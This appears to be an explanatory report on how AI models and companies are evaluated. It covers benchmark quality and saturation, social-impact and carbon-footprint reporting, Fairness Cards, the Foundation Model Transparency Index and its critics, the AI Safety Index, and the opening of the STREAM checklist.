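Some of the flaws are easy to overlook. Researchers often borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Other benchmarks require a strict answer format, and a model loses marks for getting the format wrong even if the answer is correct. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately.

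The percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even with a generous allowance for this, a large share of benchmarks came with no argument that they measured the right thing.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) looked at more practical qualities. They interviewed more than 20 people who make or use benchmarks, drew up 46 criteria and scored 24 well-known benchmarks on each, from 0 for ignoring the criterion to 15 for fully meeting it. The criteria include whether experts helped with the design, whether the code works and whether there is anyone to contact about mistakes. At least two researchers scored each benchmark and had to agree on the result.

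MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects and one of HELM's scenarios, came last with an average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce their original results, and 14 had neither repeated tests nor estimates of statistical uncertainty.

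A low score from Reuel and colleagues doesn't prove that a benchmark's questions are bad. They gave every criterion the same weight, so clear comments in the code count as much as a definition of the ability being tested. They also said they had not assessed construct validity, which would take specialists in each subject. A benchmark could therefore do well on their criteria and still measure the wrong thing, but a benchmark that nobody can rerun is hard to trust.

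### Benchmarks that stop telling models apart

Even a good benchmark becomes less useful when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between the top models and their scores are near the highest that anyone seems able to reach. They measured this with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores:

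R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The standard error is roughly the difference expected from chance alone. The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

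That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 2.3 points and an index of about 0.05, or low saturation. But they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't distort the comparison. The test then counts as having 20 questions, which raises the standard error to about 10 points and the index to about 0.86, or high saturation. When they tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

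They also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but that trend was not statistically significant by itself. The researchers concluded that keeping the questions secret doesn't help prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter, and secrecy may still be worthwhile to prevent train-test overlap.

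Saturation can mean that a task is more or less solved, if the test is valid and every leading model gets nearly everything right. But the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the leading models are all stuck at 40% can look just as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers refresh their questions and decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Until they do, a shop choosing between models that are tied on a public test would learn more by trying each of them on a few hundred of its own e-mails.

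## Evaluating social impact: who tests for bias, privacy and environmental cost

HELM tested models for bias and toxic language as well as accuracy, but it did not assess how developers treated the people who labelled the data. No agreed list of a model's social effects existed, so developers could choose which ones to examine. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) proposed a list for models that produce text, images, sound or video. They based the list on workshops with experts from companies, universities, civil society and government.

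They sorted the effects by where someone could test for them. Testers can examine seven kinds in the model itself, or in components such as its training data, before anyone decides what to use the model for.

| Category | What a test can look like | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Count which words the model associates with each group and how positive they are | A detector may flag a harmless fact, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population |
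| Cultural values and sensitive content | Put questions from an international survey of values to the model, or score its text for toxicity | Testers often treat a whole country as one culture |
| Disparate performance | Run the same test in several languages or dialects and report each result | There are too many combinations of groups to test, and little data on small ones |
| Environmental costs | Run software that tracks energy use while the model trains | Nobody agrees on what to include |
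| Privacy and data protection | Prompt the model to see whether it repeats phone numbers or other personal details | Confirming a leak may require the training data |
| Financial costs | Multiply the hours of computing by the hourly price | This leaves out staff and many other expenses |
| Data and moderation labour | Compare workers' conditions and psychological support with a published standard, such as the Fairwork principles | Outsourcing hides the conditions |

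Bias and disparate performance are easy to confuse. A model shows bias if it makes every nurse in its stories a woman, and disparate performance if it misreads complaints more often when they are written in a dialect. Prices can also differ between groups, because companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a language that was rare in the training data can break into more tokens. The furniture shop might therefore pay more to sort the same complaint in one language than in another.

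An outsider with access to the model can test its output, how well it works for different groups and, to some extent, whether it leaks personal details. Only the developer has full records of the energy, money and labour that went into building it.

The other effects depend on how people use the model. Solaiman and colleagues group them under five headings: trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of power, jobs and creative work, and the wider environment. Testing for these looks more like social science. For example, researchers can survey people repeatedly about their trust in a model's answers, or measure how much workers earn per minute with its help. Privacy belongs on both lists. A test of the model can show that it reveals somebody's medical history, but finding out whether that person lost a job as a result requires a study of people.

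### What developers and outsiders publish

The Evaluating Evaluations (EvalEval) Coalition, a group of researchers that includes Solaiman, used the seven categories to check which social impact evaluations had been published. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues searched developers' websites between July and October 2025 for everything published at the release of 186 models, from technical reports to press releases. They then collected 248 other sources, mainly peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. Third parties independent of the developer produced 211 of these. Developers produced 17, and in the remaining 20 a developer tested its own model alongside other developers' models.

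Each report got a score from 0 to 3 in each category. A report that didn't cover the category scored 0, and a vague remark such as "We check for X" scored 1. A concrete result without much explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to understand the test scored 3. For energy and money, a report could earn a 1 by naming the chips and the running time, since readers could estimate both from those. Two people scored 390 of the items independently and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

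| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The right-hand column counts a source once for each model it tested. Outside evaluators mostly tested what they could observe by using a model. They reported nothing on labour, where they depend on the developer for information.

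Reuel and colleagues report average scores of 0.77 for developers' reports and 2.64 for third parties'. This comparison makes developers look worse than they are, because their release reports got a zero for every category they left out. Outside papers were not penalized this way, so one on toxicity lost nothing for ignoring privacy. The outside papers had also all passed peer review, where referees expect authors to explain their methods. Developers left out about two-thirds of the categories and averaged about 1.7 on the ones they reported, which is a fairer figure to compare with 2.64. So they skip most of the tests and explain the rest less thoroughly than outsiders do.

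Developers' reports were still less detailed than outside ones after a statistical model adjusted for the provider, its country and the year. The paper says this holds in all seven categories, but its table supports only six, because there were no outside results to compare in the seventh, labour.

Environmental reporting has fallen the most. Its average score, calculated from quarterly figures, was about 1.7 for models released in 2022, 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Part of the drop could come from a change in who was releasing models, since the sample has 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest.

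The evidence for a general decline in bias reporting is weaker. The average fell from about 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the last quarter covered, the highest since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 models, so it doesn't prove a recovery either. The search ended before any 2026 models came out.

Reports on open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, gave more detail on money and probably on the environment. Openness made no clear difference in the other categories. Universities had the highest average across the seven categories, at 0.77, followed by companies and non-profits at 0.56 each and government bodies at 0.36. The universities' lead came largely from their scores on environmental costs and disparate performance. But the sample contains only eight university models, three of them from one project, compared with 155 models from companies.

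Some evaluation results appear only well after a model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Large model also came long after release.

### Why developers drop these tests

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations. One, at a for-profit company, said that such tests tend to run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies publish nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

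An academic explained that businesses already treat toxic language as a risk to their reputation but are less likely to see unequal performance that way. This fits the table, in which sensitive content is the category that developers omit least often.

Interviewees also said that good tests don't exist for most of the categories, that designing them takes a lot of time, and that some organisations lack the staff. These reasons are plausible for privacy and labour, but they don't explain the fall in environmental reporting, which developers had managed a few years earlier.

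The interviews are only suggestive evidence. Only five of the ten people worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found them through their own professional contacts. The interview guide also called for showing people the charts of reporting trends before asking what caused them, which encourages people to explain a decline they might not have noticed. Still, an employee has little to gain from admitting that a company plays down bias, so the admission deserves some weight.

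### The carbon cost of training, worked through

Training emissions are a good example because the arithmetic is simple:

energy used (kWh) × carbon intensity of the electricity (grams per kWh) = emissions (grams)

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of electricity, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. It is high for coal and low for hydroelectricity.

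BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that more than a thousand researchers built in a project called BigScience. They trained it on a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, started from the number of hours for which its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the training) had run. They multiplied this by the chips' rated power of 400 watts:

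1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh, or about 433 MWh

433,196 kWh × 57 g/kWh ≈ 24.7 million grams, or about 25 tonnes

If the electricity had come from a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, training BLOOM would have released about 173 tonnes. The emissions figure therefore reflects where the developer trained the model more than how efficiently. Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used less energy (324 MWh) than BLOOM but released more carbon, about 70 tonnes. To compare models on equal terms, *LLaMA* (2023), the paper introducing a later Meta model, applied the American average of 385 grams per kWh to all of them. At that rate, OPT would have released about 125 tonnes and BLOOM about 167, which reverses their order.

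The 25 tonnes also exclude the emissions from keeping the computers switched on, connected and cool, which Luccioni and colleagues estimated at 14.6 tonnes, and BLOOM's share of the emissions from manufacturing the equipment, which they estimated at 11.2 tonnes. Including these brings the total to 50.5 tonnes, about twice the original figure. Even this total relies on a minimum estimate for manufacturing the chips, because Nvidia, which makes them, did not publish those emissions.

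The researchers measured the whole system's power during training at 200 kW, which comes to about 570 MWh over 118 days, but their separate figures for the chips and the idle equipment add up to 690 MWh. The likely explanation is that a chip's rated power already includes what it draws when idle, so they counted some energy twice. Using the measured power would lower the total from 50.5 tonnes to about 44, which is still well above 25.

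Trial runs add to a model's emissions. In the BigScience project, the final training caused only 37% of the emissions from computing electricity, because the team had first trained several smaller models and run other experiments. Luccioni and colleagues estimate the whole project's emissions at about 124 tonnes, including those from idle equipment and manufacturing.

None of this includes people using the finished model. For 18 days, the researchers measured a copy of BLOOM running on 16 chips in an American data centre and answering about 558 requests an hour. It caused about 19 kg of emissions a day. At that rate, one copy would take more than three and a half years to match the 25 tonnes from training, but a thousand copies would take less than a day and a half. Keeping the model in memory, ready to answer, used roughly three-quarters of the energy.

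An outsider can apply the same formula to a model whose developer discloses nothing, but the result depends on guesses. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's footprint at 220 tonnes, against a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. The researchers could discover this mistake because BLOOM's developers had published the facts, but nobody outside the company would know about a similar mistake for a closed model. Developers may not have all the facts either. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that some firms renting out computing power won't reveal even the postcode of their data centre.

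A useful report would therefore give the energy used, the grid's carbon intensity and a list of what the total includes, so that a reader could recalculate the emissions for another grid. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, "25 tonnes" would score 2 by itself and 3 with the method and context.

### Fairness Cards

Bias can't be calculated with a formula, as carbon emissions can, and a small change in the test can alter the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is why fairness research has made little overall progress despite years of work. Two teams can test the same model in different ways, reach opposite conclusions and leave out the details that would explain why they disagree.

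To demonstrate this, they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, 3,200 times. Each prompt concerned a Christian or Muslim man or woman working as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. They used four kinds of task and counted how often the answers contained words associated with stereotypes. The table gives the rate for whichever of the four groups fared worst.

| Task | Answers with stereotyped words, worst group |
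|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| Explain an incident at work | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who used a 5% threshold would pass the model on the memos and fail it on everything else. The difference between memos and stories is convincing, but the one between memos and job applicants could be due to chance, because each figure rests on 200 answers and either could have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

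The experiment is also better evidence about stereotyped wording than about unequal treatment. In the stories, all four groups exceeded 5%, and across all tasks combined no measure differed by more than six percentage points between groups, so an auditor checking for equal treatment might reasonably have passed the model.

In a second test, the researchers told a model from the French company Mistral that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which. They added irrelevant facts, for example that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe didn't like travelling. With the model set to answer more predictably, it picked Elena in 50% of the answers and Philippe in 26%. When they allowed more randomness, it picked the two almost equally often. The model generated justifications for either choice. One answer described birdwatching as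 a hobby that people can pursue near home, and another described it as one that often requires travel.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that a Fairness Card accompany any model that someone releases, compares with others or claims to have made fairer. It would have eight compulsory parts:

- the exact model and version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
- the intended users and the uses that are off limits
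- which harms the test covers, and from whose point of view
- which groups the testers compared, including combinations such as Muslim women
- the prompts, their variations, the randomness settings and the number of answers
- how the testers scored the answers and what counted as a pass
- what the developer did to reduce bias, and what got worse as a result
- how the developer will monitor the model after release

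The card must also report how often the model refuses to answer each group's questions. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, but a model that answers one group's questions and declines another's treats the groups unequally, even if all its answers are polite.

An academic paper could use a shorter card, while a company would have to cover the whole product, including its filters and standing instructions. A company that can't release its test data would have to explain why and still describe the test. Mitchell and colleagues already asked for results by group in their model card. The Fairness Card adds the details of the test, which matter much more for a model that writes free text than for one that detects smiles.

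### Whether bias can be measured without a use

A more basic objection is that bias means little unless we know what the model is for. A stereotyped villain may be harmless in a parody and harmful in a school textbook. The furniture shop needs to know whether the model treats complaints as less urgent when the customer has a foreign name, not whether it writes fair stories. On this view, the business using the model should do the testing, and a general fairness score from the developer could give it false confidence.

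Proponents of testing accept much of this. Solaiman and colleagues call context critical, but defend testing a model on its own, partly because such tests can find patterns that would be unacceptable in any use. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that if fairness varies with context, people need comparable evidence about how it varies, so everyone must describe their tests in the same way. They add that the card standardises what testers disclose but does not define what counts as fair.

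This reply is a good defence of disclosure, but it doesn't show that a developer can measure bias in general. The Qwen experiment even supports the objection, since its result depended heavily on the task. If the shop read on a card that a model had passed a test on personnel memos, it would learn mainly that nobody had tested the model on complaints. That is worth knowing, but the shop would still have to run its own test, such as changing only the names in a few hundred complaints and checking whether the model's decisions changed.

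The objection is much weaker outside bias and cultural values. A model that outputs a stranger's phone number is faulty in any application, and the emissions from training have already occurred by the time anyone uses the model. Developers therefore can't cite context as a reason to leave out privacy or training emissions.

Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a developer could fill in a Fairness Card honestly and still choose prompts that make its model look good. An outsider who read the card would at least know which prompts the developer had used, and could try others.

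## Scoring companies on disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model, from the sources of the training data to the number of people using the product. It is much broader than the study by Reuel and colleagues, which graded developers' reports on seven kinds of social impact. Researchers from Stanford's CRFM and other universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No new edition had appeared by early December 2026, although a journal published Wan and colleagues' paper on the third edition that year. The latest scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have replaced.

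A company gets points for disclosing its practices, whatever they are. It can earn the point for describing its data workers' pay and conditions even if the pay is low. If a company scores high, the furniture shop can look up a lot about its model, but the score doesn't measure how well the model will sort the shop's e-mails.

### How the index works

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, each worth one point. The researchers drew them from earlier studies and public debate. The indicators fall into three domains, and the last column of the table gives the average share of the points that companies earned in 2025.

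| Domain | What it covers | Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Indicators in 2025 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | The data, labour, computing and money that go into the model | 32 | 34 | 27% |
| Model | The model's design, abilities, risks and safeguards | 33 | 30 | 46% |
| Downstream | Who uses the model, under what rules and with what effects | 35 | 36 | 49% |

In every edition, two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, then discussed their disagreements. They initially agreed on about 85% of decisions in the first two editions and 89.4% in the third. Companies could then contest their scores. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten companies in the first edition replied and eight disputed at least one score.

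The way the team gathers information has changed more. In 2023, the researchers searched for information the ten companies had already made public, which was slow and might have missed things. For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), they asked companies to write reports answering all 100 indicators. Companies could include information they had never published, which became public with the report. Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached agreed.

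In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed. The team wrote reports for six others that seemed too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and used an AI agent to help search for information. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed, and on an average of eight it missed information they had found. The 2023 searchers, who had no such help, probably overlooked some information too.

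Companies can raise their scores by contesting them. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41, after companies responded to their initial scores. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the index.

### One indicator and three answers

To earn the point for one upstream indicator, a company must disclose both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used for the model's final training run.

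In 2024 Meta passed by answering that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. AI21 Labs passed in 2025 with a vaguer answer of about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them Nvidia's and 40% Google's. Meta's 2025 answer, that training had taken 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, failed because it gave the type of chip but not the number. That total could mean 10,000 chips running for about a month or 20,000 running for about 15 days.

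For some purposes, though, the answer that failed is the most useful of the three. Meta also gave the chip's power rating, 700 watts, so a reader can estimate the energy and emissions in the same way as for BLOOM, using the American average of 385 grams per kWh:

7,380,000 hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 5.17 million kWh

5.17 million kWh × 385 g/kWh ≈ 1,990 tonnes

Meta's own figure, before subtracting clean energy purchases, was 1,999 tonnes. Nobody could make this check from the number of chips alone. The chip count is more useful for working out how large a computer a competitor would need. Anyone designing a yes-or-no indicator has to choose one of these purposes in advance.

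### The report that companies fill in

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani and colleagues turned the indicators into a template for companies to fill in regularly. They based it on six principles. At their best, social media companies' reports already met three by putting everything in one place, following a clear structure and giving readers enough context to interpret the figures. Those reports generally did not meet the other three, which require companies to let outsiders decide the contents, use standard items and state their methods.

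The researchers hoped that companies would save money by using one report to meet overlapping requirements from several governments. They also had evidence that outside scoring can influence companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, rates technology companies on privacy and free speech, and high scorers such as Apple publicised their results. But voluntary reporting can fade. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, and new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply.

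For the 2024 edition, companies answered all 100 indicators for the first time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) called the results "rudimentary forms" of the proposed reports. On average, companies each disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Several revealed how much computing they had used or clarified that they hadn't employed people to create training data. The average score rose from 37 to 58. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, while OpenAI gained only one point. The indicators hadn't changed since 2023, so the higher scores mean the public learned more, although much of the improvement came from asking companies directly.

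Interest then declined, much as it had in social media. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Companies can also use the reports to say that they are withholding information. In 2025 Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged on 33 that it did not disclose the answer. Google acknowledged the same on 30 and sometimes gave a reason, such as the risk that details about its training data would help someone tamper with the data. Readers learn more from an explicit refusal than from silence, although both generally score zero.

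### What companies disclosed in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46, including Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the points on average. They earned 25% on how much people use the model and for what, 26% on computing, and 29% on the model's users and impact. They scored much higher on their rules for users (69%) and on safeguards for businesses building on the model (75%). Every company published its terms of use, which also help protect the company in court.

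Of the 13 companies, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though the press had reported many licensing deals. Ten disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Twelve published tests of their model's abilities, which help to sell it, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost, which was about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer.

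IBM earned every upstream point, which shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But a $10 million model is cheap by the standards of the largest developers, and OpenAI or Google may have more to lose by revealing its methods. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about the computing used in training for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's score doesn't show how much the same disclosures would hurt a company competing to build the most capable model.

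With only 13 companies, one company's score can make two groups look different. The table gives average scores for several pairs of groups, first with IBM and then without it. The European Union's code of practice is a set of guidelines that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act.

| Groups | All 13 companies | Without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses / other companies | 68.0 / 28.6 | 59.0 / 28.6 |
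| Wrote its own report / index team wrote it | 54.1 / 25.0 | 47.3 / 25.0 |
| Main model downloadable / not downloadable | 50.0 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 34.9 |
| Signed the EU code at least partly / did not sign | 45.0 / 33.8 | 37.9 / 33.8 |
| Based in the United States / elsewhere | 43.0 / 35.5 | 36.5 / 35.5 |

Only the first two differences remain large when IBM is excluded. The first probably reflects the demands of business customers. The second is partly a result of the method, since companies that wrote their own reports could include unpublished facts. These companies may also be more open in general, since they averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, compared with 3.5 for the others.

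The difference for downloadable models was small on average, but scores varied widely among the companies that released them. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose downloadable models were far more prominent, averaged about 30. A company can let anyone download a model and still reveal little about how it made the model.

The Stanford institute behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclosed this and said it didn't affect the scores. Outsiders can check that claim to some extent, because Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes the report behind each company's score.

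### How much of the 2025 fall is real

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition. The average score had dropped from 58 to 41 (17.2 points before rounding), but the two averages cover different companies. Nine companies were in both editions, and the table also gives the 2023 scores of the six that were in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
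|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The nine companies' average fell by 6.1 points. The other 11 points come from changes in who took part. Five developers left after 2024, and they had averaged 62.6, which had lifted that year's overall average by 2.6 points. Four companies joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) and averaged 21.5, which pulled the new average down by 8.5 points:

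2.6 (developers leaving) + 6.1 (change among the nine) + 8.5 (companies joining) = 17.2

So nearly two-thirds of the headline fall says nothing about whether any company became more secretive.

Even the 6.1-point drop is not a consistent comparison, because all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the index team wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. For the seven that wrote their own both times, the average fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. The decline was that small only because IBM and Writer improved so much. The other five all lost points, and the median change among the seven was a loss of six points.

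Wan and colleagues also changed most of the indicators. They kept only nine of the 100 as they were, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. They deliberately made several stricter. The old indicator on abilities accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a company could earn a point with a phrase as vague as "text generation". A company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pre-training. Other indicators became easier. For example, companies need to name only their five largest data sources in each category, and can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information they lack. The stricter changes may account for the typical six-point loss, but nobody can tell without scoring the same reports under both sets of indicators.

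Finally, the team scores each company on one main model, which can change. Mistral's was a small downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points because the public knew less about its main product, but the company may not have become more secretive about any particular model.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Companies stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Some companies also fell behind others scored under the same rules. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 apart in 2025. The new indicators may suit IBM better, but they are unlikely to explain a 60-point increase in the gap. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to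 last and OpenAI from second to fifth.

The evidence therefore supports a decline in transparency at certain companies, most clearly Meta, but not a 17-point decline across the industry as a whole.

### The charge that companies score points for paperwork

The sharpest criticism came in October 2023, within days of the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and a fourth author (2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They said a rich company could raise its score by hiring people to write something on every indicator, without changing anything that mattered. They compared this to a gun company handing out leaflets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent.

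The critics' best example was GPT-4. OpenAI had refused to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, yet GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100 and earned half the points on methods and basic facts about the model. The critics thought most machine learning researchers would have given it zero.

They also argued that the index penalised open research projects. The first edition had scored BLOOMZ, a model that volunteers built on top of BLOOM and whose weights and data were public. It lost points because its makers hadn't reported things such as how many people it affected, which they couldn't know because anyone could download the model and run it privately. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for such a model. They also found plain mistakes, including a point lost for not disclosing who owned the computers, although this was in the BLOOMZ paper.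 Their corrected score was 85. They acknowledged that they had an interest in the result, since they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

The index's authors replied to some of this in correspondence that the critics quoted. They said a developer who released a model's weights could score on six indicators, including those on access and on tracking changes. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points without releasing its weights. By their count, releasing the weights and the data, which they considered the two most fundamental steps, was worth three points out of 100. On questions about users' data, the index's authors said a developer could earn the points by stating that it didn't store or sell any. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might ask about.

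The critics were right about GPT-4, and the reply about weights was weak. The critics' claim about open projects is harder to defend. Developers of downloadable models had the higher average in all three editions, and StarCoder, an open project for writing code, had the top score in 2024, with 85. But its makers earned that score after the index team started asking for written reports, which fits the complaint that points go to whoever fills in the form.

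The 2025 edition addressed several of the objections. Wan and colleagues admitted that earlier editions had given points for disclosures that weren't useful. They now count a test as reproducible only if the developer publishes its code and prompts. The critics had objected that small developers who rent computers may not know their energy use, and such developers can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The team also published how much scores changed after companies responded, as the critics had asked, and Lambert reviewed the new indicators.

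The index still has only one indicator specifically for releasing model weights. But Wan and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of AI companies, which is close to what critics said it was from the start. They leave out universities and non-profits because those organizations' practices differ.

A more basic problem is that the team scores what companies write and can't inspect their records. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's sample answers, which makes them easy to compare. They include specific figures, but readers have to take IBM's word for them.

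### Grading conduct as well as disclosure

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also grades how companies behave. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already occurred and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

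Whistleblowing shows how the two indexes differ. The Stanford team asks whether a company discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. The institute's reviewers also considered what happens to people who speak up. They found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

Judging conduct requires more discretion. The experts decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't check a grade as easily as a count of yes-or-no answers. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company's grade can depend partly on whether it shares a policy position. The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't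 distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

Of the eight companies that appear in both indexes, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the top three in each. The two rankings' agreement is only weak confirmation, because the institute's experts had to rely largely on what companies disclosed. DeepSeek is the main exception, as it ranked fourth of the eight for disclosure in 2025 but seventh in the institute's grades. It had disclosed more about its computing than most companies, but by June 2026 it had not published a safety framework.

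## Reporting tests for dangerous capabilities: the STREAM checklist

Before releasing a new model, the largest developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards, so a mistake in these tests could do far more damage than a mistake in a leaderboard score. Outsiders usually get too little information to spot such mistakes. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies rarely explain why they think their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but didn't say how it had reached that conclusion or what would change its mind.

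STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about tests for dangerous capabilities. Eight people designed it, including some from the policy institute GovAI, the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, and Stanford. They published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 outside experts. Version 1 covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks.

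STREAM assesses how well a report describes a test rather than how good the test is. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as the report let readers see its flaws. An excellent test described in one line would fail. A high grade therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe, or even that it was tested properly.

### What the checklist asks for

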